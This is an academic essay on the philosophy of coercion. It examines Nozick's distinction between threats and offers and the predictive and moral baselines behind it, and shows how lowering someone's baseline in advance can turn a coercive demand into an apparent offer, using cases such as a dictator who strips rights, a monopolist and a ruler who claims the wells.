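# Baseline manipulation and coercion by an agent that sets people's options

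## Threats, offers and Nozick's two baselines

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what another person does. People appeal to it when they say that a contract signed at gunpoint does not bind, or that a bank clerk who opened the vault for a robber deserves no blame. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides it into physical and volitional forms. In physical coercion, one person pushes, drags or locks up another, who need not do anything. In volitional coercion, the victim acts because someone has arranged things so that acting is the only way to avoid a harm.

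For centuries, writers on coercion mostly had rulers in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant all discussed it as a power that states hold and use to enforce the law. As late as 1966, the philosopher J. R. Lucas took imprisonment as the central case. In 1969 the American political philosopher Robert Nozick published an essay, also titled "Coercion", that left force aside and dealt only with coercion that works through the victim's own choice. Most later philosophers writing on coercion have worked within his framework, including many who disagree with his answer.

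To threaten someone is, roughly, to say that you will make them worse off if they refuse. Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the baseline, and a different baseline can make the same words an offer instead of a threat. The choice of baseline matters more when the party making the demand can also change the other's situation beforehand, because that party may then get through a welcome offer what would otherwise have taken a threat.

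### The highwayman and the travel agent

By convention, P is the proposer and Q the recipient. A proposal is a statement that P will bring about one thing if Q complies and another if Q does not. This use of the word is technical. In ordinary speech, a proposal is something one is free to turn down, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, that freedom is in doubt in cases of coercion. The definition also excludes menaces that do not depend on what Q does, such as "I'm going to kill you", which may terrify Q but sets no condition for Q to meet.

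Take a highwayman who stops a traveller and demands her money or her life. If she keeps her purse, he will kill her; if she hands it over, he will not. Now take a travel agent with a holiday to sell. If the customer pays, she gets the holiday; if she keeps her money, she does not. One is a robbery and the other is ordinary business, yet both fit a single formula:

P will bring about C if and only if Q does A.

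For the highwayman, A is keeping the purse and C is the traveller's death; for the travel agent, A is keeping the money and C is going without the holiday. The highwayman could also truthfully say that he will let the traveller live if and only if she pays. A drug company with the only cure for a fatal disease could say "your money or your life" to a patient and be offering to save her. Since the same wording can express a threat or an offer, something outside the proposal must determine which it is.

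The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure for telling threats from offers. One splits the proposal into two conditionals, one for compliance and one for refusal, and picks the one whose outcome Q, the person receiving the proposal, likes less, since the gap between the two outcomes is what gives Q a reason to act. One then compares that outcome with the baseline. The traveller likes death less than losing her purse, and people who keep their purses are not normally killed for it, so refusing would put her below the baseline and the highwayman's proposal is a threat. The customer would rather have the holiday than not, so the outcome to check is the one without it. Nobody normally gives her free holidays, so refusing leaves her at the baseline and the proposal is an offer. If Q is indifferent between the two outcomes, the proposal still counts as an offer, though not a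 tempting one.

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the word "throffer" for a proposal that combines an offer with a threat, promising a gain for complying and a loss for refusing. He was thinking of the line in *The Godfather* about an offer a man can't refuse. In his example, a man offers Q £100 to kill someone and threatens to kill Q if Q does not do it.

| Proposal | If Q complies | If Q refuses |
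|---|---|---|
| Offer | Better off than the baseline | No worse off than the baseline |
| Threat with no reward attached | No better off than the baseline | Worse off than the baseline |
| Throffer | Better off than the baseline | Worse off than the baseline |

Under the procedure above, a throffer is a kind of threat. The test depends only on the outcome Q likes less, which here is death, so the £100 does not change the result.

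Steiner also noticed that the pressure a proposal puts on Q depends on the difference between complying and refusing, which can be the same whether or not P is threatening. Suppose P offers Q £100 for signing, or instead threatens to take £100 from Q for not signing. Either way, Q is £100 better off signing. The baseline determines whether the pressure comes from a prospective gain or loss, not how strong it is. Baselines are therefore irrelevant if coercion is simply a matter of strong pressure.

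Nor is every threat serious enough to coerce. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, asks how much better it is for Q to comply and escape the threatened consequence than to refuse and suffer it, and requires that the difference reach some minimum, *n*:

utility of complying − utility of refusing ≥ *n*

Death is so much worse than losing a purse that the highwayman's threat meets any plausible threshold for coercion. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not, since most people would rather have the knotted laces. An intermediate case is a man who threatens to throw ink over Q's $200 blazer unless Q gives him $199, so that giving in saves Q one dollar. Zimmerman admits that his intuitions about whether this is coercion are unclear, and he thinks they should be, because the concept probably has no sharp boundary there.

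### What Nozick required

Nozick set out conditions that are meant to be necessary and jointly sufficient for coercion. Somewhat simplified, P coerces Q if and only if all of these hold:

1. P is trying to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to that claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
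4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

The list describes keeping Q from acting, but it also covers getting Q to act. The highwayman wants the traveller to hand over her purse, which is the same as wanting her not to keep it.

Under the last two conditions, an attempt counts as coercion only if it succeeds. If the traveller laughs and rides on, the highwayman has tried to coerce her and failed. He has also not coerced her if she takes his pistol for a toy but gives him the purse out of pity, a variation Kiener uses to show how much coercion depends on the victim's reasons. Most philosophers have followed Nozick in requiring success. Others, including the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, think of coercion as a technique that a person may use well or badly, so for them the failed highwayman was still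 coercing. The disagreement has little bearing on consent or blame, because there the question of coercion arises only once Q has given in and there is an act to judge.

Condition 3 is too broad as it stands, because it also fits the travel agent. Like the highwayman, he would like his customer not to keep her money, and he announces a consequence of keeping it (no holiday) that makes keeping it less attractive than paying. If he makes the sale, he meets every condition on the simplified list. To exclude ordinary commerce, Nozick had to distinguish the highwayman, who makes refusal worse than it would otherwise have been, from the travel agent, who does not. He based this distinction on what he called the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

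### Expected in two senses

The word "expected" in Nozick's phrase is ambiguous. It can refer to a prediction, as when a commuter expects the 8.15 to be late, or to what people ought to do, as when a teacher expects her pupils to tell the truth, whether or not she thinks they will. The phrase covers both senses, so it yields two baselines. The predictive baseline, which Kiener calls statistical, is what usually happens, or what would have happened without the proposal. The moral baseline is what would happen if P did what P owes Q. The two baselines coincide in the highwayman case, since travellers usually keep both purse and life and have every right to. In Nozick's best-known cases, they can differ.

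In Nozick's slave example, an owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a task that is unpleasant, but less so than a beating. Against the predictive baseline this is an offer, because complying spares the slave a beating he would otherwise have got, and refusing leaves him no worse off. Against the moral baseline it is a threat, because the owner has no right to beat the slave, or to own him, and a beating for refusing leaves the slave far worse off than the owner ought to leave him. Nozick thought that a slave who does the task to avoid the beating is coerced, and nearly everyone who has discussed the example since has agreed.

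**The regular supplier.** P sells an addict, Q, his usual dose for $20. Today P says that Q will get it only if he beats up a man P has picked out. (In Zimmerman's retelling, P demands a disagreeable task in addition to the money.) On the predictive baseline this is a threat, because Q was going to have his dose for $20 and refusing now leaves him without it. On the moral baseline it is an offer if we suppose, as Zimmerman does, that morality requires P not to supply illegal drugs, since refusing then leaves Q exactly where he would have been had P behaved properly. Nozick called the proposal a threat.

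**The stranger.** Nozick also considered a variation on that case. The police have arrested Q's usual supplier, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest offers to give Q the drug if and only if Q beats up a certain person. Q is as desperate as before and may hear the same words, but this time he had no prospect of a dose, so on the predictive baseline refusing leaves him no worse off. The stranger does not owe Q the drug either, so the proposal is an offer on both baselines, and Nozick classed it as one. The two cases differ in what Q could have counted on that day, and it matters to the example that the stranger did not cause the shortage.

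Q is in the water far from land and nearly exhausted when P comes by in a boat. No one else is near. P says he will take Q to shore if and only if Q promises him a large sum of money. Q would have drowned had P never come by, so by that baseline refusing leaves him no worse off and P is making an offer. But perhaps the baseline should be what usually happens when someone in a boat comes across a person drowning, which is that they pull him out. By that baseline, P is threatening to leave Q to drown. So even a purely predictive baseline requires deciding which facts to hold fixed.

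The moral baseline alone does not settle whether P's proposal in the drowning case is a threat, because that depends on what people owe to strangers in distress. If P has a duty to carry out an easy and safe rescue, leaving Q in the water gives him less than P owes him, so the proposal is a threat; without that duty, it is an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this case with throwing someone overboard, which plainly violates that person's rights, and notes that if refusing an easy rescue violates none, a passer-by may demand an exorbitant price without threatening or coercing anyone.

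When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses the one whose course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather be treated as morality requires than be beaten as usual, so the moral baseline applies and the owner has threatened him. The addict would rather buy his dose at the usual price than have a supplier who does the right thing and sells him none, so the predictive baseline applies and the supplier has threatened him too. The stranger's case doesn't need the rule because the two baselines agree. The drowning man's case depends on the details. If he would otherwise have drowned but P owes him a free rescue, he prefers the rescue, so the moral baseline applies and P's demand for money is a threat.

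Zimmerman uses an old puzzle about freedom to explain why Q's preference matters. A traveller with a pistol at her head pays because she wants to live, so she does what she most wants to do given the choice in front of her. If being unfree means having one's desires frustrated, the puzzle is which desire the highwayman has frustrated. The answer is her desire not to face that choice in the first place. She would much rather have stayed in the situation she was in before he spoke, when she could keep both her money and her life. The same idea separates threats from offers in general. Q is glad, or at least willing, to move from the situation before an offer to the situation after it, but strongly wants not to make the corresponding move when the proposal is a threat. Where there are two candidates for the earlier situation, Nozick uses the same preferences to choose between them. Later writers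 have objected to giving the recipient's wishes that role.

### Consent, blame and wrongness

Much moral and legal reasoning starts from whether the slave's owner threatened him or made him an offer, even though the beating is equally bad either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* explains that courts need this distinction to decide whether a defendant broke the law voluntarily or because someone else forced them to, and that it can also help settle whether a crime such as rape or extortion took place.

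Consent is the clearest example. A patient's agreement to an operation usually makes it permissible if she agreed because someone offered her something she wants, but not if she agreed because someone threatened her. Hobbes, however, held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", at least where the promise saves the promiser's life and no sovereign forbids it, and Aquinas thought that acting out of fear of violence did not make an act involuntary. The modern view is less forgiving of people who obtain agreement through fear, so it requires a way to identify them.

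The reasoning about blame is less direct. A coerced person may have an excuse, because terror has destroyed her ability to choose, or a justification, because giving in was permissible under the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that justification will cover more cases than excuse, since most people who face a threat keep their heads and weigh what to do. Pressure alone doesn't seem to make someone blameless, because temptation can be as strong as fear. People have done terrible things to others for money, fame or love, and few of us let them off just because the prize was enormous. If threats reduce blame and equally forceful offers do not, something other than force must explain the difference, and the usual candidate is the baseline.

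How we judge people who give in to threats also affects whether others make threats, an incentive that has no parallel in shipwrecks and storms. The more readily a community excuses those who comply, the more reasonable it becomes to comply, and the better threats work. A harsher rule makes victims harder to move and threats less worth making, but it means blaming some people who complied at gunpoint.

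The label also bears on whether P did wrong. Coercion counts against an act but doesn't always make it wrong, since hardly anyone thinks a society could manage without police or parents could raise small children without occasional threats. Zimmerman traces the presumption against coercion to freedom and gives two reasons for it, one utilitarian and one Kantian. The utilitarian reason is that P has made it impossible for Q to satisfy her strong desire to stay where she was. On the Kantian view, the frustrated desire matters less than P's failure to acknowledge Q as a fully rational being.

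A threat can be serious enough for one of these purposes but not for another. Kiener imagines someone who threatens to break Q's window unless Q kills a man. The threat wrongfully interferes with Q, but it doesn't excuse the killing. It might also be too slight to void Q's consent to a contract, since Q could refuse and claim the cost of the glass afterwards. The legal theorists Mitchell Berman and Kimberly Ferzan explain this variation differently. Berman concludes that no single concept of coercion works in all these settings, while Ferzan thinks that the conditions stay the same and only become more or less demanding. On either view, classifying a proposal as a threat does not by itself settle questions of consent or blame.

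An offer can also be objectionable, usually because it is exploitative, which means that P takes unfair advantage of Q's weak position, whether or not P helped create it. Suppose a worker's labour adds 100 a day to the value of what a firm produces, and there is no other employer within reach. The firm pays her 15 a day. She is better off than she would be without the job, and if the firm neither caused her predicament nor owes her anything more, the proposal is an offer on both baselines. Even so, the firm has used its position to keep 85 of the 100. The same complaint applies to the stranger with the drugs, and to the man in the boat if he has no duty to rescue anybody. The philosopher Joan McGregor, however, holds that a party that knowingly uses great bargaining power over someone who depends on it to avoid a serious evil is coercing that person, wherever the power came from.

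Most theorists distinguish exploitation from coercion, and the distinction has practical consequences. Exploitation typically leaves the exploited person better off than if the two parties had never met, so banning the bargain may hurt the person the ban was meant to protect. Banning highway robbery does not hurt its victims in this way. But the same party can coerce people and then exploit them. An employer on an island might stop the inhabitants from building boats and then offer them work at very low wages, which they accept with relief because they would otherwise starve.

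## How lowering the baseline turns a threat into an offer

In Nozick's example, a stranger offers an addict his drug if he will beat someone up. Suppose the stranger had the addict's usual supplier arrested in the morning so that the addict would have nobody else to turn to. When the stranger makes the same proposal that afternoon, refusing it still leaves the addict as he was just before it. A test that compares only those two situations counts this proposal as an offer too, even though the stranger created the need he is offering to meet.

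Baseline manipulation means changing a person's circumstances, expectations or entitlements in advance so that a later demand counts as an offer instead of a threat. People who give in to threats can often get out of a contract or avoid some of the blame. These protections usually don't cover people who accept offers, so anyone able to manipulate baselines would have a way round them.

### An argument in four premises

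The stranger's telephone call is one instance of a general argument:

1. P coerces Q only if P threatens Q.
2. P threatens Q only if refusing P's proposal would leave Q worse off than the baseline.
3. The baseline is Q's situation when P makes the proposal.
4. P can worsen that situation earlier without making any proposal.

If all four are true, P can get from Q what would otherwise have required a threat, without threatening or coercing anyone.

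Most writers on coercion accept the first premise, as Stevens (1988) acknowledges in *Coercive Offers*, which rejects it. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey, for example, thought that power exercised through bribes and rewards was "clearly distinct from coercion". The second premise distinguishes the highwayman from the travel agent, even though both attach an unwelcome consequence to keeping one's money.

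The third premise sets the baseline at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the baseline as Q's situation prior to the proposal. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls theories of this type "coercee-focused", because they explain coercion by how a demand changes the situation of the person who receives it. Setting the baseline this way makes the test practical to apply, since one needs to know only where Q stood just before P spoke and where she would stand if she refused. It also prevents anyone from reopening an ordinary bargain by pointing to everything that led up to it. The drawback is that P's earlier conduct counts only through its effect on Q's position, and this works in his favour, because the worse off he has already left her, the harder it is for a refusal to leave her worse off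 still.

As for the fourth premise, people can seriously harm each other without proposing anything. In one of Zimmerman's examples, P knows that Q is going boating and cannot swim, and he secretly removes the life-jacket from its compartment. The boat capsizes. P then offers to rescue Q, which he could easily do, in return for her life savings. He makes no proposal until she is in the water, and by then she will drown without one.

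P can get as much by lowering Q's baseline and then making an offer as he could by making a threat. Let W be Q's well-being at the start. Q has something worth *v* to her, and P wants her to do a task that would lower her well-being by *c*, which is less than *v*. P could threaten to take the thing unless she does the task. Or he could take it first, lowering her well-being to W − *v*, and then offer to return it if she does the task.

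| | Q's position just before the proposal | If Q complies | If Q refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| P threatens to take the thing | W | W − *c* | W − *v* |
| P takes it, then offers to return it | W − *v* | W − *c* | W − *v* |

In the second row, complying gives Q back *v* and costs her *c*, so she ends at W − *v* + *v* − *c* = W − *c*. She therefore chooses between the same two outcomes in both rows. The pressure on her to comply, which Steiner measured by the gap between those outcomes, is also the same in both rows, at *v* − *c*. Only her starting position differs, and under premises 2 and 3 that is enough to turn the threat into an offer.

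The comparison holds Q's preferences fixed. The thing is worth *v* to her before and after she loses it, and the burden of the task is *c* throughout. If losing the thing made her frantic, or taught her to live without it, she would face a different choice, and one could attribute the result to her state of mind. But she does the task in both rows without any such change.

The two methods differ somewhat in practice. A threat works only if Q believes it, and when it works P never has to carry it out. If P takes the thing first, Q doesn't have to believe that he will harm her, because he already has. But P has to do the harm every time, and Q goes without the thing until she gives in. Someone with plenty of power and a poor record of keeping his word might well prefer to take the thing first.

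### The dictator and the ten rights

The philosopher Daniel Lyons gave an early example in a 1975 article, "Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers". As Zimmerman tells it, a dictator wants his subjects to perform a series of disagreeable tasks. To gain leverage, he takes away all their civil rights and liberties, then gradually hands them back, each as a privilege conditional on some task. Each proposal is an offer if the task is less disagreeable than going without the right.

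In an invented example, Q starts at 100. The dictator takes ten rights worth 6 each to her, which leaves her at 40. He then returns them one at a time, each in exchange for a task that makes her 4 worse off. Each deal therefore leaves her 2 better off than she was before it.

| Stage | Q's position |
|---|---|
| Before the dictator acts | 100 |
| After he takes ten rights | 40 |
| After the first deal | 42 |
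| After the fifth deal | 50 |
| After the tenth deal | 60 |

At the end Q has all her rights again but is still 40 below where she began, because each of the ten tasks left her 4 worse off. Yet she gained from every agreement, and she would have been foolish to turn any of them down if she looked only at the choice in front of her. If the dictator had told her at the outset to do ten tasks or lose ten rights, she would have ended at 60 by complying and at 40 by refusing. She ends at the same levels by accepting or refusing all ten offers.

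Whether the dictator's proposals are offers or threats depends entirely on the baseline they are measured from. She is at 40 before the first deal and 42 before the second, and refusing either one leaves her where she was. The baseline in premise 3 rises by 2 with each agreement and never returns to 100, so no refusal leaves her below it. Measured from 100, the first proposal is a threat with no reward attached, since she ends up below 100 whether she accepts (42) or refuses (40). Only the removal of her rights makes her worse off, and at that stage the dictator has not proposed anything.

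The dictator could also have charged more. Q gains from any deal that costs her less than 6, so at a price of 5.9 she would accept all ten and finish at 41. The most he can extract is the 60 that he took, so to get more he must first take more. If he takes fifteen rights of the same value and keeps the price at 4, Q falls to 10, and the fifteen deals then bring her up to 40. She gains 30 from his offers instead of 20, so a test that considers only the deals would rate this harsher dictator as more generous, even though she ends up 20 worse off than in the original example.

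The figures are based on the assumptions that a right is worth 6 to Q regardless of how many others she has, and that she loses nothing during the time she is without it. Neither assumption affects the main point. If the first right she recovers is worth more to her than the last, the dictator can demand more for it. Her time without the rights is a further loss that none of the deals compensates her for.

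Lyons had a second case, in which P takes nothing from Q. P has owed Q money for so long that she has given up hope of seeing it. She asks one last time, and he says that he will pay if she does some disagreeable task for him. She would rather do the task than go without the money, so if the baseline is what she can now expect, P has made her an offer. He lowered that baseline simply by failing to pay, and the more hopeless a debtor he has been, the better his proposal looks. Lyons thought that the debtor's and the dictator's offers are coercive because each of them ought to hand over what he is offering without conditions.

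### Four more test cases

The dictator lowers Q's baseline in the most obvious way, by taking something she already has. Other methods lower it without taking anything from her, and an account of coercion that handles the dictator's case may not handle those methods.

**The second highwayman.** Stevens imagines a robber who points a gun at a traveller's head and tells her that he is going to kill her. Some time later, with the gun still at her head, he says "Your money or your life", and she pays. His announcement sets no condition, so it isn't a proposal in the technical sense. But it changes what she expects from riding home to dying on the road, and the chance to pay is a great improvement on what she now expects.

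He has not yet taken anything from her. Suppose he also never intended to kill her, and would not have done so if she had kept quiet. Then she would have lived if he had made no demand, although she had every reason to think otherwise. An announcement of this kind takes almost no effort, so a theory that sets the baseline by what Q reasonably expects is easier to manipulate than one that sets it by what would really have happened.

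**The penicillin buyer.** P quietly buys up all the penicillin on the market, then offers some at an outrageous price to Q, who has an infection. Zimmerman, who devised the case, is inclined to call this coercion. P has deprived Q of the chance to buy penicillin from someone else at the usual price, but unlike the dictator, he has taken nothing she already had. P may have broken no law, every seller may have been happy to deal with him, and he may never have heard of Q until she came to him for help.

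The last two cases are illustrations made up for this discussion and do not come from the literature.

**The free supplier.** Q runs a small shop and pays 10 a month for accounting software that is worth 30 a month to her, so it leaves her 20 a month better off. P releases an equally good program for free. Q and everyone else switch to it, and within three years the rival firms have closed. P then shuts down the free program for all its users. A month later, P offers Q a new account on condition that she put all her card payments through P, at fees that cost her 25 a month. If she accepts, she is 5 a month better off than with no software. If she refuses, she still has no software.

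P did Q no harm during the first three years. She was 10 a month better off than she had been with the old suppliers, a total of 360, and she welcomed every step. Under the new terms she is 15 a month worse off than she would have been with those suppliers, so her losses will cancel her gains after two years. In the dictator's case, Q is worse off from the first day. Here, anyone who claims that P has lowered Q's baseline must decide whether the earlier gains count, and must compare her position with what it would have been if the old suppliers had survived.

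The order of events also matters. If P had announced the condition while the free program was still running, Q would have lost something she was used to having by refusing. On the predictive baseline, the proposal would then have been a threat, like the one the addict's regular supplier makes when he raises his price. P avoids this by ending the service first and making the offer a month later. The second highwayman does the same thing when he announces a killing before he states his terms.

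Suppose every household in a country may draw water from the public wells for free. The ruler then decrees that the wells are his and that nobody else has a claim to the water, but he lets households keep drawing it if each gives him a day's work every week. On the predictive baseline this is a threat, because the households had free water until then. If the baseline is instead what he owes them, and the law determines what he owes, the proposal is an offer, because under his decree a household that refuses and goes thirsty still has everything it is owed.

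If the baseline is a moral one, Q's entitlements are part of her situation when the ruler makes his proposal, and he has already changed them. If people have a claim to water whatever a decree says, the manoeuvre fails. It succeeds only against theories that base what people are owed on rules that P can change.

| Case | What P does first | What P proposes later | What P has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
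| Dictator | Takes civil rights | To return each right for a task | What Q has |
| Second highwayman | Says that he will kill Q | To spare Q for her money | What Q expects |
| Penicillin buyer | Buys up the supply | To sell Q a dose at an outrageous price | What Q can get from others |
| Free supplier | Outcompetes its rivals, then ends the free service | To restore it if Q accepts costly terms | What Q can get from others, after a period of benefit to her |
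| Ruler | Cancels a legal claim to water | To allow its use for a day's work a week | What Q is owed |

### Stevens's argument that some offers coerce

Stevens uses his highwayman to attack the first premise. He begins from three claims that cannot all be true: that P coerces Q only if P threatens her, that some offers are coercive, and that no proposal is both a threat and an offer. He accepts the last two and rejects the first.

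Stevens claims that no proposal is both a threat and an offer, and cites Nozick's observation that people welcome offers and shun threats. Nobody can welcome and shun the same proposal at the same time. Offers also seem to add to the options a person believes she has, whereas threats seem to reduce them. Stevens's table for classifying proposals, which compares the value to Q of each action with and without the proposal, leads to the same conclusion.

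By these standards the second highwayman is making an offer. Suppose the traveller values being alive with her money at 100, being alive without it at 90, and being dead at 0. An ordinary highwayman moves her from 100 to a choice between 90 and 0. The second has already led her to expect death, so his demand moves her from 0 to the same choice. She is glad of the demand, and she now has two options where she thought she had one.

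Stevens then imagines this man defending himself. He was only making an offer, he says, and he increased the number of alternatives open to her, so his proposal needs no justification. Nobody would accept that. His demand replaces something worse, the plain announcement that he would kill her, but Stevens argues that this does nothing to justify or excuse the demand or to make it less serious. From this he builds the following argument:

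- If threats could coerce and offers could not, there would be a morally relevant difference between two proposals that were alike in every respect except that one was a threat and the other an offer.
- There is no such difference.
- Therefore threats are coercive if and only if offers are. Some threats are coercive, so some offers are too.

The first step relies on the widely held view that coercion always calls for justification. If only the ordinary highwayman coerces the traveller, then only he should have coercion to justify. One objection is that two acts can be equally wrong without being the same kind of wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that coercion is morally neutral in itself and that particular uses of it are wrong because of other facts about them. Others hold that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. Both highwaymen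 propose to murder the traveller if she keeps her money, so on the second view they are equally wrong for the same reason, even if only one of them is coercing her.

Stevens himself nearly provides the basis for this objection. He explains why people feel that threats and offers differ morally by saying that it is generally wrong to carry out the consequence of refusing a threat, such as shooting someone, and generally not wrong to carry out the consequence of refusing an offer, such as not giving someone a holiday. But the consequence of refusing either of his two highwaymen is murder, and that alone might explain why we judge them alike.

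But someone who says that the second highwayman behaves just as badly and yet coerces nobody must still decide whether his victim consented to give up her purse, and whether she is to blame if he demands a crime instead of money. It would be very odd to answer these questions differently for the two travellers. If the answers are the same, consent and blame no longer depend on whether someone was coerced, and settling questions of consent and blame was among the main reasons for defining coercion.

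One objection to the second step, that there is no morally relevant difference, is that the two robberies differ in another respect. In the second, a man with a gun has already told the traveller that he is going to kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is itself a threat in one ordinary sense of the word, though an unconditional one that isn't meant to make her do anything. So the example compares a threat with a different threat followed by an offer, rather than with an offer alone, and the second robber may seem no better than the first because his earlier words make his later ones menacing too.

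To meet the complaint, we would have to remove the earlier menace and keep everything else the same. That is difficult, because something else must then explain the traveller's low expectations. If she is dying of a disease and P proposes to sell her the cure, his proposal is plainly an offer. But if she refuses, P lets her die rather than shooting her, and many people think this difference matters. Whatever lowers her baseline probably matters morally in its own right. There may be no two proposals that differ only in that one is a threat and the other an offer, in which case Stevens's second step is only vacuously true.

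Even so, the complaint offers less support than it seems to for the view that only threats coerce. Writers on coercion normally reserve the word "threat" for claims meant to influence what the recipient does, so a defender of that view would have to widen premise 1 to include unconditional threats. The wider premise would cover the highwayman but not the penicillin buyer or the free supplier, who need not threaten anyone at any stage.

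A simpler view is that the highwayman is committing one robbery and has paused partway through. If he said "I am going to kill you unless you pay" in one breath, everyone would call it a threat. It is hard to believe that waiting a minute, or even an hour, before adding "unless you pay" would turn it into an offer. Anyone persuaded by this has reason to doubt premise 3 rather than premise 1, because premise 3 sets a new baseline each time he speaks.

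### Which premise to reject

Stevens is not alone in giving up the first premise. Zimmerman concedes that the owner in Nozick's slave example is making a genuine offer, and holds that an offer can coerce when P actively prevents Q from being in a better situation before he makes it. Lyons's formula, which Zimmerman quotes, requires P to know that Q is rationally reluctant to give what he asks in return. Q must also know either that she has a right to the thing from P on easier terms, or that he would have given it to her on easier terms if the chance of this trade had not come up. The dictator's subjects have a right to their liberties for nothing, so his offers fit the formula. The penicillin buyer's offer may not, because Q may have no right to his stock at the old price, and he might never have had any penicillin to sell her without the prospect of charging more.

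One can also reject the first premise by counting force as coercion alongside threats, as Lamond does. On this view, the dictator's police coerce his subjects when they drag speakers off platforms and lock the meeting halls, before he has proposed anything. One could then reply to the whole argument that only this earlier act is coercive. But that reply doesn't cover the penicillin buyer, who has not used force on anyone.

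Theorists who think coercion requires a threat can keep the first premise and reject the third. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard work, compares the result of refusing with how well off Q ought to be, rather than how well off she is when P speaks. Nozick's rule does the same whenever Q prefers what morality requires to what usually happens. Michael Gorr would give Q's preferences a controlling role in every case, even when the predictive and moral baselines agree. The encyclopedia also presents Zimmerman's proposal as a change of baseline, to the situation Q would be in without P's special interference. On that description he disputes the third premise, although in his own terms he disputes the first.

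Some philosophers reject the second premise and try to distinguish threats from offers without a baseline. Berman, following Vinit Haksar, asks whether it would be wrong for P to do what he says he will do. Lamond looks at P's intention, and asks whether he is proposing to impose a disadvantage on Q because she does not want it. Neither account requires us to settle how well off Q was before the proposal, so lowering her position in advance does not by itself change the verdict. McGregor also does without a baseline, relying on bargaining power instead, but she holds that some offers are coercive and so rejects the first premise as well.

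The fourth premise is hard to deny because it only describes what people are able to do. How much they can achieve by doing it depends on which of the other three premises a theory rejects and what replaces it. For example, if the baseline becomes what P owes Q, the dictator's offers count as threats again, but anyone who can rewrite the rules, as the ruler can, has a reason to reduce what he owes first.

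## Baselines set by what would have happened

The predictive baseline does not depend on what P owes Q, so two people who disagree about morality can still agree on whether P threatened Q. However, it combines two comparisons that can give different results. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed another baseline in a 1973 essay, "Coercion and Moral Responsibility".

- The usual baseline is what normally happens to Q, or to people in her position.
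- The no-proposal baseline is what would have happened to Q if P had not made this proposal.
- The non-intervention baseline is what would happen to Q if P did not do the thing he says he may do.

All three coincide in the highwayman's case, but they differ in cases involving shopkeepers, drug dealers and parents.

### Steiner's three values and Stevens's four

Steiner used the no-proposal baseline and compared the desirability to Q of complying with the proposal (*a*), of refusing it (*b*), and of what would have happened without it (*n*).

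- Offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- Threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- Throffer: *a* > *n* > *b*

Steiner's formulas leave out every proposal that Q would rather refuse. Stevens objects that people do turn down offers and defy threats. If P offers Q a handful of beans for her cow, he has made her an offer even though she will probably prefer the cow, which makes *b* greater than *a*. If he demands her money and says he will otherwise give her a tongue-lashing, he has threatened her even though she may well prefer the tongue-lashing.

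One could fix that by no longer requiring *a* to exceed *b*. But suppose P says to Q, "Take these beans for your cow or I will kill you." Stevens calls this a throffer, because P has added beans to one choice and death to the other. Steiner's formulas classify it as a plain threat, because Q would rather P had never come. A single value for Q's life without the proposal doesn't show what P has done to each of her choices, so Stevens uses two values.

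| | Given P's proposal | Without the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Q does what P wants | *a* | *c* |
| Q does not | *b* | *d* |

One then compares the two values in each row. If P changes the value of only one choice, raising it is an offer and lowering it is a threat. If he raises the value of one choice and lowers that of the other, he makes a throffer, which Stevens considers a separate category and not a kind of threat.

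Suppose the addict's regular supplier normally charges $20 but today will give him the drug free if and only if he beats someone up. In invented figures, the dose is worth 60 to the addict, $20 is worth 20, and the risk and distress of the beating are worth −30.

| | Given P's proposal | Without the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Q beats the man up | 60 − 30 = 30 | 60 − 20 − 30 = 10 |
| Q does not | 0 | 60 − 20 = 40 |

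The value of beating the man up rises from 10 to 30, and the value of not doing so falls from 40 to 0, so this is a throffer on Stevens's criteria. Steiner would set *n* = 40, *a* = 30 and *b* = 0, which makes it a threat. Only someone who was already going to beat the man up and pay for his drugs would get the gain that Stevens finds in the top row. The addict had no such plan, so Steiner's answer seems closer to how he would see it. On both accounts, refusing leaves him 40 worse off.

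If another dealer nearby also sells the drug for $20, the addict can refuse P and still end at 40. The bottom row no longer changes, so P has made an offer. The addict will turn it down, since complying would leave him at 30.

Stevens's criteria also have a gap. P might tell Q that he will break one of her legs if she pays and both if she doesn't. This proposal lowers the value of both choices, so it fits none of the three categories. The simplest fix is to call a proposal a threat whenever refusing leaves Q worse off than the baseline, regardless of what happens if she complies.

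### Price rises and Frankfurt's baseline

Suppose a village shop has sold bread at 3 a loaf for years and now charges 4. A customer who refuses to pay goes without bread that she would normally have had for 3, so on the usual baseline the shopkeeper has threatened her. Frankfurt thought this showed that the usual baseline was wrong. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a university ethics handout, summarises Frankfurt's argument as being that a merchant who raises his prices is only making a poorer offer. The no-proposal baseline has the same problem if the price would otherwise have stayed at 3. Stevens acknowledges that on his own criteria every price rise by a monopolist is a throffer.

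One could reply that these are threats too small to coerce anyone, which may be true of bread but not of a medicine with a single seller. The usual baseline also changes with time, so P can lower it by treating Q badly for long enough. Once the shop has charged 4 for a few months, 4 is the usual price and the same terms are an offer. A slave-owner who has never beaten anyone makes a threat the first time he tells his slave to do a task or be beaten. If he then beats the slave every morning for a year, the same demand counts as an offer.

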